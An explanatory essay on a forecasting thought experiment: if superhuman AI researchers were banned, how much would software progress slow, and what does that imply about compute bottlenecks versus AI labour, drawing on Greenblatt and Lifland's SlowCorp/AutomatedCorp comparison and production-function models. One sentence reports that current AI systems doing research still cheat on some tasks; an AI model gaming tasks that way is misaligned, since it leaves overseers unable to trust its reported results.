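# If superhuman AIs were barred from AI research, would progress fall back to the speed of human companies?

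## What does the thought experiment ask?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use a thought experiment to judge how much of the speed of AI research comes from the researchers and how much from their computers. In an imagined future, AIs more capable than any human scientist do the research and have advanced the field very quickly. A new rule then bars AIs from AI research, and human companies take over with all the chips, published methods and trained models the AIs leave behind. The question is how fast progress would be from then on.

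If progress slowed by a large factor, the AI researchers must have been contributing much that chips alone could not, whereas if it hardly slowed, computing power was limiting it, whoever did the research. Forecasters care because companies are now trying to automate AI research, and the same facts affect whether automation would greatly speed up progress or soon run into a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the case for a shortage: research needs both thinking and computing, and if more of one is little use without more of the other, a growing supply of AI researchers ends up waiting for chips.

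In the basic case, AIs may go on serving customers, but they may not propose an experiment, write its code or interpret its result. Human researchers may study the models they inherit and build on them. The basic case also assumes that people can understand the work the AIs leave behind, which is generous. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expect that heavily automated research would produce fewer results that humans can read. The basic case sets that problem aside because a slowdown caused by unreadable notes would be a poor measure of the AIs' skill as researchers.

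### What AI researchers do

Most AI research is experimental. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, a program that learns from text to predict and write text, would learn faster if its training texts came in a different order. She writes the code for the change, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares the two. If the gain looks real, she repeats the test on larger models, because some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a big one. Changes that still help go into a full training run, which processes an enormous amount of data on many thousands of chips. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose signatories come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

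Toner and colleagues divide the work by the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor running experiments, fix bugs, make programs more efficient and assemble data. The boundary is loose, and according to the workshop report, nobody has a detailed, widely accepted picture of how the work breaks down. In the thought experiment, all of these tasks pass from AIs to people on the day of the ban, while the computers that run the experiments stay the same.

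### Software progress and research compute

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, separates two broad reasons AI systems improve: more computing power and better software. Its example of the first is OpenAI's GPT-3, which was essentially a larger version of GPT-2 but could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. "Software" here covers nearly everything else that goes into an AI system, including the structure of the model, the training procedure, the choice and quality of data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model. Software progress means improving any of these so that the same computing power yields more capability. *AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, describes it as models reaching the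 same capabilities with less computation.

That second wording lets us measure it by tracking, year by year, how much computation is needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, the amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Language models improved faster. Forethought quotes an Epoch estimate that their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Allowing for improvements that this estimate leaves out, Forethought puts the doubling time at roughly 6 months.

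These figures are rough, and they leave out techniques that let a model do something no earlier model could do with any amount of computation, since those gains do not show up as savings in computation. Forethought thinks such gains may have mattered more than efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some innovations depend on scale, so it may be hard to keep software progress fast without also enlarging the training runs. If so, software and computing power are less separable than the definition suggests. The timeline below still uses a doubling rate because it is the most convenient unit of speed.

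Research compute is the computing power available for experiments and training runs. It excludes the chips that serve customers. It also excludes the chips that run the AI researchers themselves, because those chips supply labour, which the thought experiment varies.

In this scenario, "compute-limited" means only that research compute stays fixed while the researchers change. People often use the term more strongly, to mean that compute already sets the pace of research and better researchers would not speed it up. Starting with that stronger meaning would assume the answer to the question.

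A fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as software improves, because a given experiment then needs less computation. The human companies inherit that benefit along with the hardware, but it does not help them with experiments on the scale of the largest training runs, which use a large share of the chips however good the software is.

### What an intelligence explosion is supposed to be

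The term "intelligence explosion" goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would lead to one and leave human intelligence far behind. Recent definitions are a little narrower. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that fits years of advances into months or less. Forethought also requires that progress keep getting faster and that it end in AI well beyond human ability. The thought experiment requires only that the AIs were fast, so this report uses the term more loosely, to mean a period in which AIs that do AI research make progress much faster than human researchers did, possibly at an accelerating rate.

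Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two steps. First, AIs that can do research expand the research workforce far more than hiring could. They estimate that once AIs reach expert level at running costs like those of current systems, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Second, this workforce produces better AIs, which enlarge and improve the workforce again. Several frictions work against this loop: easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

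Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software feedback loop, in which AIs write better software for AIs, from a chip technology loop, in which they design better chips. The thought experiment covers only the software loop, for two reasons. First, a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Second, if the number of chips grew at the same time as the researchers changed, nobody could tell which had altered the pace. In reality, the supply of chips would probably keep growing.

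None of this has happened yet. Chan and colleagues report company figures showing that AI systems at Anthropic, a leading developer, completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Most of the work was still done under closer human direction, and the systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others, so people have to step in. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would need, though newer systems are probably getting close.

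### One timeline, three comparisons

"Slowdown" and "speed-up" can each refer to several different pairs of speeds, and an invented timeline helps to keep them apart. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imagined companies with equal compute and different staff. One is a future AI developer with 4,000 researchers and engineers and 10 million H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The timeline follows a single company of that size. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that AI researchers would take up a fifth of the chips, so in the timeline 8 million chips go to experiments and training runs throughout. The other 2 million run the AI researchers while there are any, and serve customers the rest of the time.

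Speed is measured in software doublings a year, where each doubling halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The starting speed of 2 doublings a year matches Forethought's estimate of one every 6 months. The dates and the other speeds are made up.

| Date | Who does the research | Chips for experiments and training | Software doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2030 | 4,000 people | 8 million | 2 |
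| January 2031 | AIs | 8 million | 10 |
| December 2031 | Better AIs | 8 million | 16 |
| January 2032, after the ban | 4,000 people | 8 million | 1 |

Over 2031 the AIs improve their own software, and their pace rises steadily from 10 to 16 doublings a year. That comes to about 13 doublings in total, which would have taken the human staff six and a half years at their old pace. By December, training a model of a given ability takes about one eight-thousandth of the compute it took a year before. Then the ban takes effect and the same 4,000 people return, as skilled as when they left.

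The slowdown factor is the rate of software progress with AI researchers divided by the rate with human researchers, at the same level of technology and research compute. Between December 2031 and January 2032, the rate falls from 16 to 1, so the factor is 16. Both groups have the same chips, methods and models to work from, so the whole difference comes from who is doing the research.

The speed-up factor compares rates of progress at the start of the year. It is the rate just after AIs replace human researchers divided by the rate just before, which in this timeline is 10 divided by 2, or 5. Again, the chips and the technology are the same for both rates, but here the technology is that of 2030, and the AIs are the ones that existed in January, before a year of improvement. Forecasters want this number when they ask what automating research would do at first, but nobody can observe it until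 AIs replace the researchers.

Whether progress returns to its old speed depends on how fast the human company works after the ban compared with before the explosion. In the timeline, it achieves 1 doubling a year after the ban, down from 2 before the explosion. The staff and chips are the same in both cases, and only the technology differs. A year of very fast research has given the staff far more efficient software to experiment with, but it has also used up a great many discoveries, presumably the easier ones first. The figure of 1 is invented, on the assumption that losing the easy discoveries slows research more than the better software speeds it up. Under other assumptions, it could have been 2 or 4.

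The three results, 16, 5 and one half, describe the same company over little more than a year. In this example the slowdown factor (16) is larger than the speed-up factor (5) because the AIs got faster by a factor of 1.6 during 2031 and the human pace afterwards was half what it had been, and 5 × 1.6 × 2 = 16. Someone who knew only the slowdown factor would also need the 1.6 and the 2 to calculate the speed-up factor.

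We also can't tell from a large slowdown whether people would end up slower than they used to be. Suppose the AIs had reached 64 doublings a year by December and the human company then managed 4. The slowdown factor would still be 16, and progress would feel very slow to anyone used to the year before, but the company would be moving twice as fast as in 2030.

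## How does the argument run, and where does it come from?

The argument built on the thought experiment is short. With research compute fixed throughout, it has three steps:

1. If human researchers replaced the superhuman AIs, software progress would slow by a large factor.
2. Only the researchers would have changed, so the AIs' labour must have been contributing a great deal.
3. Replacing human researchers with AIs should therefore speed up software progress by a large factor. (This step needs an extra premise.)

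Nobody has observed the slowdown, so the argument starts from a judgement that people would be much slower than the AIs. This is easy to accept, because it is hard to picture 4,000 people keeping up with a huge staff of AIs that are each more capable than any of them. But someone who believes that chips limit the pace of research has no reason to accept it, since they would expect people with the same chips to run almost as many experiments and learn almost as much from them. The argument therefore cannot persuade a consistent sceptic. It counts against anyone who believes both that people would be far slower than the AIs and that AIs would be hardly any faster than people.

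The second step follows almost directly from the set-up. But it compares AI researchers with human ones, so it does not show that compute is unimportant. Removing 90% of the chips might slow progress just as much as removing the AIs.

The third step is missing an assumption. If the government lifted the ban after a week and the same AIs returned, progress would go back to its earlier pace, so the speed-up would equal the slowdown. But forecasters are interested in the earlier speed-up, when AIs first take over from people. In the invented timeline above, that speed-up was only a factor of 5, while the slowdown was a factor of 16. To infer the early speed-up from the later slowdown, we have to assume that AI researchers have a large advantage over human ones at the start of the explosion as well as at the end.

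### The closest published argument

The version with a ban has no known author and doesn't seem to have appeared in print before, though an argument this simple may well have come up in conversation or in a forum thread. Some people have proposed restricting automated research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a ban on intelligence explosions to keep progress at a "more historic pace", but he offers it as a policy and does not use it to work out how much the AIs were contributing.

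The most similar argument is in "Slow corporations", a guest post published on the AI Futures blog in May 2025. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, with help from Eli Lifland. Neither the post nor the comments under it mention a ban. The argument about a ban is best understood as the post's argument in reverse.

The timeline above is based on a future AI developer that Greenblatt and Lifland call NormalCorp. Their other two companies are SlowCorp, a weakened version of NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp, which NormalCorp might become once AIs do all the research.

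| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the level of the median researcher at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies, if they expanded rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
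| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The row for time shows serial speed, which is how fast one researcher thinks and works, as a multiple of a human's speed. AutomatedCorp has fifty years because each of its researchers works fifty times as fast as a person and so does fifty years of work in a calendar year. SlowCorp has a week because each of its researchers works fifty times slower than a person and so does about a week's work in a year. The number of chips falls as the time rises, which keeps the total at 10 million H100-years, where an H100-year is one chip running for a year. In effect, all three companies have 10 million chips for one calendar year and differ only in their researchers.

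Taken literally, the table would also give AutomatedCorp a hardware advantage. It could spend five of its fifty years on a single training run on 50,000 chips. A real company staffed by fast AIs would have only a tenth of a calendar year for that run, so it would need 2.5 million chips at once, and engineers would have to be able to split the run across all of them. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore tell readers to ignore any advantage from giving the chips more time, and likewise to ignore the difficulty SlowCorp would have keeping 500 million chips busy for a week.

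This matters because fast thinkers still have to wait for their computers. If a training run takes three months, an AI that works at fifty times human speed waits the equivalent of more than twelve years for the result. It can spend that time on other experiments or on theory, but thinking faster does not shorten the run. One reader of the post found that these hardware problems still dominated the comparison despite the instruction to ignore them. The reader suggested giving SlowCorp 10 million chips that each run fifty times faster than an H100, and AutomatedCorp 10 million that each run fifty times slower, so that every company has the same number of chips and its hardware keeps pace with its staff.

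### Who works at the three companies

About 300 of NormalCorp's staff are experienced AI researchers and engineers, and the company employs perhaps a fifth of the thousand best in the world. Most of the others are ordinary technology workers it hired over a few years by paying well. SlowCorp loses everyone above and below the median, but Greenblatt and Lifland expect losing the people below it to matter less.

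AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers are copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers, each working fifty times as fast as a person. Both figures are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, and Greenblatt says his own estimates are similar. Besides faster thinking, the factor of fifty includes a factor of three from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination and from passing easier work to weaker models.

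These are favourable assumptions for a company that has only just automated its research. The first AIs able to do the work might need so much computing for each step of reasoning that the company could run fewer of them, and more slowly. The scenario therefore describes a time somewhat after full automation, when each step takes less computing. It also assumes that 200,000 copies of one AI would not all think of the same ideas. One reader warned that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over.

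The table's total for AutomatedCorp also includes the fifth of its chips that run the AIs, about ten H100s per AI. So AutomatedCorp has a little less compute for experiments than NormalCorp, but the difference is small compared with the fifty-fold changes in speed and staff.

### From ten times to twenty

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything achieved by SlowCorp, the other human company, so NormalCorp is at least roughly ten times as fast. He then argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement. Serial speed again rises 50-fold. He makes the workforce grow 50-fold this time, instead of 5-fold, because he expects each additional researcher to add less in a larger workforce. Quality also rises, though in a different way. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should be at least roughly ten times as fast as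 NormalCorp, and his best guess is around twenty times.

Both guesses allow for large bottlenecks. In a year, NormalCorp's staff do 4,000 years of work, and AutomatedCorp's do 10 million. AutomatedCorp therefore has 2,500 times as much labour, all of it from first-rate researchers, but Greenblatt expects it to make only about twenty times the progress. His figure could be right even if most of the additional labour has little effect, as long as a small part of it has some.

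Greenblatt presents these numbers as intuitions and did not derive them from data. A reader who accepted the general reasoning still thought 10 more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to manage and some work has to happen in sequence. Greenblatt answered that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel, having fifty times the staff would be equivalent to working about five times as fast, and that the AIs would also be fifty times faster and more capable.

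Greenblatt thinks the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is probably the biggest crux in the debate over whether automated research would lead to very fast progress. If AIs like these sped up software progress more than twentyfold, he finds it hard to see how the following year could bring less than three ordinary years of overall AI progress, even with discoveries getting harder. For this estimate, he assumes that the AIs arrive before 2032 and that nothing outside the company holds it back.

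### Running it backwards

A ban would turn AutomatedCorp into NormalCorp, with 4,000 people replacing the 200,000 AIs and working with the same chips. If AutomatedCorp was twenty times as fast as NormalCorp, progress would slow by a factor of about 20. If the people manage 2 software doublings a year, the starting speed in the timeline above, the AIs would have been managing 40 a year, or about one every nine days.

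Some details in the post make a large slowdown easier to believe. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, software is so efficient that training a model roughly as useful as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take 100 H100s for a week. With those methods and 8 million chips, the human company could do more than 4 million such training runs a year, or over 1,000 per staff member. Nobody could design three of these a day and study the results carefully, so a shortage of researchers would limit experiments of this size. Near-frontier experiments, which use nearly as much compute as the largest training runs of their time, would still be scarce, and a sceptic can reply that they are the ones that matter.

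But the factor of 20 cannot serve as evidence for the argument's first step. Greenblatt reached it by reasoning from SlowCorp to a speed-up, so using it as a slowdown to infer a speed-up would be circular. Using the ban version as an independent argument requires a separate estimate of the slowdown, based on what the human company could do.

In some ways that is easier than judging SlowCorp, which has 500 million chips for 800 people, or 625,000 each. One reader of the post pointed out that AI companies have developed their methods for a very different balance of people and chips, so a company with SlowCorp's resources would flounder at first. Part of its slowness would therefore come from the sudden change and would be little evidence of the value of better researchers. The company in the ban version has 2,000 research chips per person, exactly as it had before the AIs arrived, and its staff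 know how to work that way.

SlowCorp also has only a week, and people need time to start a project and switch between tasks, so they may get more than fifty times as much done in a year as in a week. Greenblatt concedes that cutting a year to a week is probably harsher than cutting fifty years to one. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute, or asking how long its staff would need to catch up with NormalCorp. The short deadline would not be a problem after a ban, because people would have as many months as they liked.

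The ban version has these advantages, but it requires us to judge researchers nobody has encountered. We know roughly what an AI company's median employee can do, so we can at least try to imagine a human company without its best people. We have no comparable experience of 200,000 AIs at work, let alone of AIs better than any person.

### Why superhuman AIs might widen the gap

AutomatedCorp has far more researchers, and they work faster, but they are no better than the best people. The thought experiment concerns AIs that surpass every human scientist, so the slowdown for them might be well above 20.

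In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo guessed that algorithmic progress would be about 5 times as fast with AIs that could do all the coding, and about 25 times as fast with AIs that could do the whole research process about as well as the best people. For superintelligent researchers, his figure was in the hundreds, perhaps 1,000, though he said he was recalling it from memory. His 25 is close to Greenblatt's 20, but the two estimates are not independent, because AutomatedCorp's numbers and speed come largely from Kokotajlo's scenario.

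The very large figure does not come from running more copies or from ever-greater speed. Patel objected that the teams behind the main advances in training have only 20 or 30 people, and that companies do not behave as if hiring thousands more would help. Kokotajlo agreed that adding researchers in parallel brings sharply diminishing returns. In his scenario the AIs go from about 20 to about 90 times human speed, but thinking faster than that barely helps because other things hold the research back.

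That leaves compute and research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from their results. With compute fixed, taste is the main thing that can still improve. Suppose human researchers learn something useful from one large experiment in twenty, and better researchers learn something equally useful from one in two. The better researchers then make ten times as many discoveries with the same chips. Succeeding in every experiment would only double their discoveries again. Further gains would require learning more from each experiment or finding ways to make experiments smaller.

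Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a survey on how much researchers' skill matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its top employee rather than its median employee. The median guess was 6 times. This is weak evidence, because it consists of eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company, but it suggests that researchers see large differences in ability even among those who already work at these companies.

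If another improvement of the same size, beyond the best human, multiplied progress by another 6, Greenblatt's factor of 20 would become 120. Nobody knows whether a further improvement would help that much. The best researchers may already be good enough that most of the remaining delay comes from the experiments, or they may be making choices that would look obviously wasteful to a more capable mind.

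Greenblatt and Lifland considered including such a step in their comparison. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the standard of the best. These changes are not symmetric, because a company may depend heavily on a few outstanding researchers but gain much less from having thousands. To make the comparison fairer, they could have lowered the ability of every SlowCorp researcher by the gap between the median and the best, and raised that of every AutomatedCorp researcher by the same amount. AutomatedCorp's top researchers would then have been far above any human. They used human levels of ability because those are easier to imagine, and because they think the first fully automated companies will probably have many AIs at about the level of the best people. We can therefore learn little from their figure of 20 about the superhuman AIs in the ban version.

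### The slow aliens

Greenblatt's step from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp assumes that improvements in staff would help about as much as similar cuts would hurt. A sceptic can reply that human researchers may happen to be about as fast and skilled as their chips can make use of, so that worse researchers would slow progress badly but better ones would hardly speed it up.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people do. The aliens have about as much computing power as we have, but their AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. Their ordinary companies resemble SlowCorp, and the automated company they imagine resembles NormalCorp. An alien sceptic could say that their researchers already make full use of the chips and that faster researchers would add little. If NormalCorp is ten times as fast as SlowCorp, the alien sceptic is badly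 wrong. A human sceptic who makes the same argument about AutomatedCorp then needs to explain why it works for us when it fails for the aliens.

The ban version is the same comparison from the faster side. AIs used to their own pace would see a company of 4,000 people much as we see SlowCorp, and they might find it obvious that handing the research to that company would cripple progress. We find this harder to see because we are used to the human pace.

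The aliens also avoid the complaint that SlowCorp's methods do not suit its resources, since they have always had slow researchers and plenty of computing power. But the reader who made that complaint suggested that companies in a world always short of research labour would have automated their searches for good training settings much earlier and arranged large training runs to finish in a day. Progress would still be slower than ours, but much faster than at a SlowCorp created overnight. That makes the gap between the aliens and us, on which Greenblatt's factor of ten depends, smaller and harder to estimate.

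The sceptic could also answer with evidence about how much our researchers in particular can get out of the chips they have. It would have to be that specific, according to Greenblatt and Lifland, because the aliens could also make general comparisons with other industries. One candidate is that AI companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, though Greenblatt doubts this makes much difference. Another is a detailed understanding of how AI research works, which might show that people already use compute nearly as well as anyone could. Greenblatt does not see how anyone could be confident of that without testing what happens when the researchers change.

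The symmetry also cannot hold at every level. AutomatedCorp's AIs could imagine researchers fifty times faster than themselves and expect another large jump, and those researchers could do the same, but a fixed number of chips presumably allows only so much progress. At the last level before the limit, the story of the slow aliens would be wrong, though it would sound as convincing as it does to us. Greenblatt accepts that there is a limit, perhaps where researchers have done all the useful theory and already know which experiments are best, but he sees no particular reason to think that people are close to it.

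## When does a large slowdown imply a large speed-up?

The third step of the argument depends on how far human researchers fall short of the fastest progress possible with a fixed stock of chips. We can make this precise with a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to inputs. Here the output is the rate of software progress, F, and the inputs are research labour, L, and research compute, C. Labour rises when researchers become more numerous, think faster or choose better experiments. We set L, C and F to 1 for the human company just before automation and then see how F changes with L.

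The examples below use two changes in labour, both based on the companies that Greenblatt and Lifland imagined. One is a 50-fold cut, the effect of slow thinking alone at SlowCorp. The other is a 2,500-fold increase, which AutomatedCorp gets from having 50 times as many researchers who each work 50 times as fast. Both leave out differences in quality, and the increase also leaves out the parallelisation penalty, the loss from adding researchers who work at the same time. The formula leaves out how hard new discoveries are to find, because we can assume that, at a given level of technology, this changes the speed of people and AIs by the same factor and so cancels when we divide one speed by the other.

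### When the two factors match

Economists often start with the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power:

F = Lᵃ × Cᵇ

To compare AIs with people who have the same chips, we divide one rate by the other. The compute term is the same in both, so it drops out:

F(AIs) / F(people) = (L of the AIs / L of the people)ᵃ

With a = 0.5, 2,500 times as much labour makes progress 50 times as fast, and removing that labour makes it 50 times slower. Both factors are the same whether the company has 8 million chips or 800 million. If research works like this, the third step of the argument is sound, and a slowdown observed after the explosion equals the speed-up at automation.

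However, the labour ratio has to be the same on both dates. If the first AI researchers supplied only 100 times as much labour as people, and a year of improvement raised that to 2,500 times, the speed-up would have been tenfold but the slowdown would be fiftyfold. Superhuman AIs at the end of an explosion would probably supply much more labour than the first AI researchers did.

Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of companies has much the same structure. The parallelisation penalty behind their staff numbers is roughly equivalent to an exponent on headcount of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Five times the staff therefore provides 3.1 times the labour, and fifty times the staff provides 3.2 times. Multiplying each by 50 for faster thinking makes labour rise about 150-fold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and about 160-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.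 Under Cobb-Douglas, these nearly equal increases in labour multiply progress by nearly the same factor, which would be about ten if the exponent on labour were about 0.46.

### When compute caps progress

Cobb-Douglas has a feature that a sceptic will not accept. It lets progress rise without limit as labour grows, however few chips there are. A more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution, can avoid this. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1, and below 1 the scarcer input caps progress. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is

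F = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

The part in brackets is the time each unit of progress takes. Before automation, researchers account for half of that time and chips for the other half. If labour falls 50-fold, the researchers' half takes 50 times as long, so the total rises from 1 to 25 + 0.5, and progress is 25.5 times slower. If labour rises 2,500-fold, the researchers' half shrinks to 0.0002, but the chips' half stays at 0.5. The speed of progress almost doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could not more than double it. Speeding up one part of a task cannot save more time than that part was taking, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

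A ban at this point would undo the doubling, so progress would slow by a factor of 2. Now suppose that, unlike in the basic case, compute has meanwhile grown 100-fold. Each unit of progress takes the human company 0.5 + 0.005, or 0.505, and takes the AIs 0.0002 + 0.005, or 0.0052. The same ban on the same AIs would now slow progress by a factor of about 97.

| Change | Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, equal weights |
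|---|---|---|
| Labour falls 50-fold, C = 1 | 7.1 times slower | 25.5 times slower |
| Labour rises 2,500-fold, C = 1 | 50 times faster | 2 times faster |
| Ban on those AIs, C = 1 | 50 times slower | 2 times slower |
| Ban on those AIs, C = 100 | 50 times slower | 97 times slower |

In the right-hand column, the slowdown depends mostly on how much compute each human researcher has. As the AIs' labour grows, the slowdown factor approaches 1 + C/L, where C is compute and L is the labour of the people who replace the AIs. When L is 1, this limit is 2 for C = 1, 11 for C = 10, and 101 for C = 100. The same formula gives the ceiling on the speed-up at automation, but with the compute available at that earlier date. So a large slowdown after the explosion implies a large speed-up at automation only if compute per unit of human labour was about the same on both dates.

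With σ = 0.5, a sceptic can therefore consistently believe both that people would be far slower than the AIs and that AIs would be hardly any faster than people, as long as the first belief is about a time when compute is plentiful and the second is about a time when it is scarce.

If labour could replace compute very easily, the error would be in the opposite direction, with the slowdown much smaller than the speed-up. With σ = 2, the same 2,500-fold rise in labour would speed up progress 650-fold at C = 1, while a ban at C = 100 would slow it only about 30-fold, because the people could use chips to make up for their small numbers.

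### Fixed chips, cheaper experiments

In the basic case, C stays at 1 if it counts chips, and the third step of the argument holds even when σ is 0.5. But the first step fails at that value, because superhuman AIs would have been only twice as fast as people, so banning them would not cause a large slowdown.

If C counts experiments of a given size, it grows whenever software improves. In the invented timeline, the AIs make software 100 times as efficient by late July 2031, so the same chips can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size. By the ban in January, those chips can run about 8,000 times as many. With C at 8,000 and the AIs' labour still at 2,500, the formula gives a slowdown factor of about 1,900, although the speed-up at automation was only 2.

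So the sceptic can reject either step, depending on which experiments matter. If small experiments are nearly as informative as large ones, the human company will have far more opportunities than its staff can pursue, and we can infer little about 2030 from its slowness. If only near-frontier experiments matter, C stays close to 1.

One reason to expect a large slowdown was the intuition that a human company with over 1,000 GPT-4-level training runs a year for each member of staff would waste most of them. Before the explosion, the same staff had far fewer runs each, so we can't use that intuition to judge how much AIs would have helped them then.

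AI researchers also run on the same kind of chip as the experiments. One reader of Greenblatt and Lifland's post saw this as an advantage for AutomatedCorp, since chips need not sit idle while the company decides what to do next. The company can also change the split. With σ = 0.5, the company in the timeline would do better to keep only about 100,000 of the 2 million chips that run its AIs and give the rest to experiments. Unlike in the basic case, research compute would then rise by almost a quarter, which would raise the speed-up from 2 to about 2.45. The speed-up would still be capped, but the extra research compute would raise the cap.

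### Do companies already balance staff and chips?

Equal weights have so far been an assumption, but Greenblatt and Lifland consider an economic reason why the real balance might be close to that. A company can spend its next dollar on staff or on chips, and if it manages its budget well, the last dollar spent on either brings the same gain. NormalCorp would then be near a balance, and both SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp would be far from it. They compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water will harvest only a little more, because land becomes the limit. SlowCorp could therefore be ten times slower than NormalCorp without AutomatedCorp being ten times faster.

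In the σ = 0.5 formula, the largest possible speed-up depends heavily on the weights given to staff and chips. These weights equal their shares of the company's research budget if the company can buy more of each input at a steady price and has chosen its spending well. AIs could then at most double the progress of a company that spends half its budget on each, but a company that spends 90% on staff could go up to ten times as fast. A twentyfold speed-up, Greenblatt's best guess, would require researchers to account for about 95% of the time that progress takes at NormalCorp.

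Greenblatt doubts that the balance matters much, partly because AI companies can't buy labour at a steady price. They can hire more people, but they effectively cannot pay to make their staff think faster, or to get much better researchers than they already have. Their spending therefore reflects only the value of an extra person of the usual kind. If headcount carries a parallelisation exponent of 0.4, about the harshest penalty Greenblatt has heard of, an extra 1% of staff adds only 0.4% to labour. If a company still chooses to spend as much on people as on chips, labour must be more valuable than the spending suggests, and its weight in the formula is 0.71 instead of 0.5. Greenblatt's point is correct, but with σ at 0.5 and an even budget it raises the ceiling on the speed-up only from 2 to 3.5, which is far below twenty.

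His other reason is that the computing power used in AI research grew more than 10 million times between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet made deep learning famous, and 2025. If there were only a narrow range in which neither staff nor chips held research back, the field should have left it long ago.

The formula makes this objection more precise. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that labour and compute are in balance today, and that effective labour has grown 100-fold since 2012 while compute has grown 10 million-fold. Then in 2012 a lack of compute would have caused 99.999% of the delay, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by about 0.0005%. If the inputs were instead in balance in 2012, a lack of compute would now cause only 0.001% of the delay, and companies would have almost no reason to buy more chips. Neither history is believable, so the simple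 formula with σ = 0.5 cannot accurately describe the role of chips over the whole period.

A sceptic can object that companies would have shifted towards chips anyway, because chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. That is true, but if σ = 0.5, it doesn't explain AI companies' huge and growing chip budgets. When compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to staff, the formula implies that a well-run company buys 10 times as much of it for each unit of labour, so its spending on compute relative to staff falls tenfold. The sceptic has a stronger argument if they count near-frontier experiments instead of chips, because the number of those experiments has changed much less as the largest training runs have grown.

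The sceptic can also use the balance to answer the story of the slow aliens. Under the formula, aliens with our chips and about 1/150 of our labour would lose less than 1% of their time to a shortage of compute. Doubling their chips would speed up their progress by only about 0.3%, so they would have no reason to ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more chips, and their employers pay for them, which is evidence that we are not in the aliens' position. Greenblatt and Lifland demanded evidence of this sort, which the aliens could not cite.

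But the aliens might find uses for spare chips. They could run every experiment at full scale, or let programs search through thousands of designs without supervision. Evolution produced the human brain through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no researchers. If compute can replace labour when labour is very scarce, the aliens would want more chips too, and human companies' demand for chips would be weaker evidence that a lack of compute is holding those companies back.

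### Methods built for another ratio

Changing the ratio of labour to compute also makes existing methods a poor fit, and the slowdown this causes need not imply a matching speed-up. The reader who expected SlowCorp to flounder for this reason pointed out that only its loss of labour corresponds to an opposite change at AutomatedCorp. If SlowCorp is ten times slower than NormalCorp, and unsuitable methods account for a factor of 2.5, then only the remaining factor of 4 indicates how much faster AutomatedCorp would be.

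AutomatedCorp would also begin with methods designed for people, which wouldn't suit it. If this had any effect, it would slow the company down, but the reader expected the effect to be small because the company has so much labour to spend on fixing the problem. Researchers working at fifty times human speed can do a year's reorganisation in about a week.

The same reader thought this also weakened Greenblatt's appeal to history. Compute grew 10 million-fold after AlexNet, but researchers had more than a decade to change how they worked. Their progress shows how well labour and compute combine when people have time to adapt, so it may not be a good guide to what would happen at a company that suddenly acquires 2,500 times as much labour.

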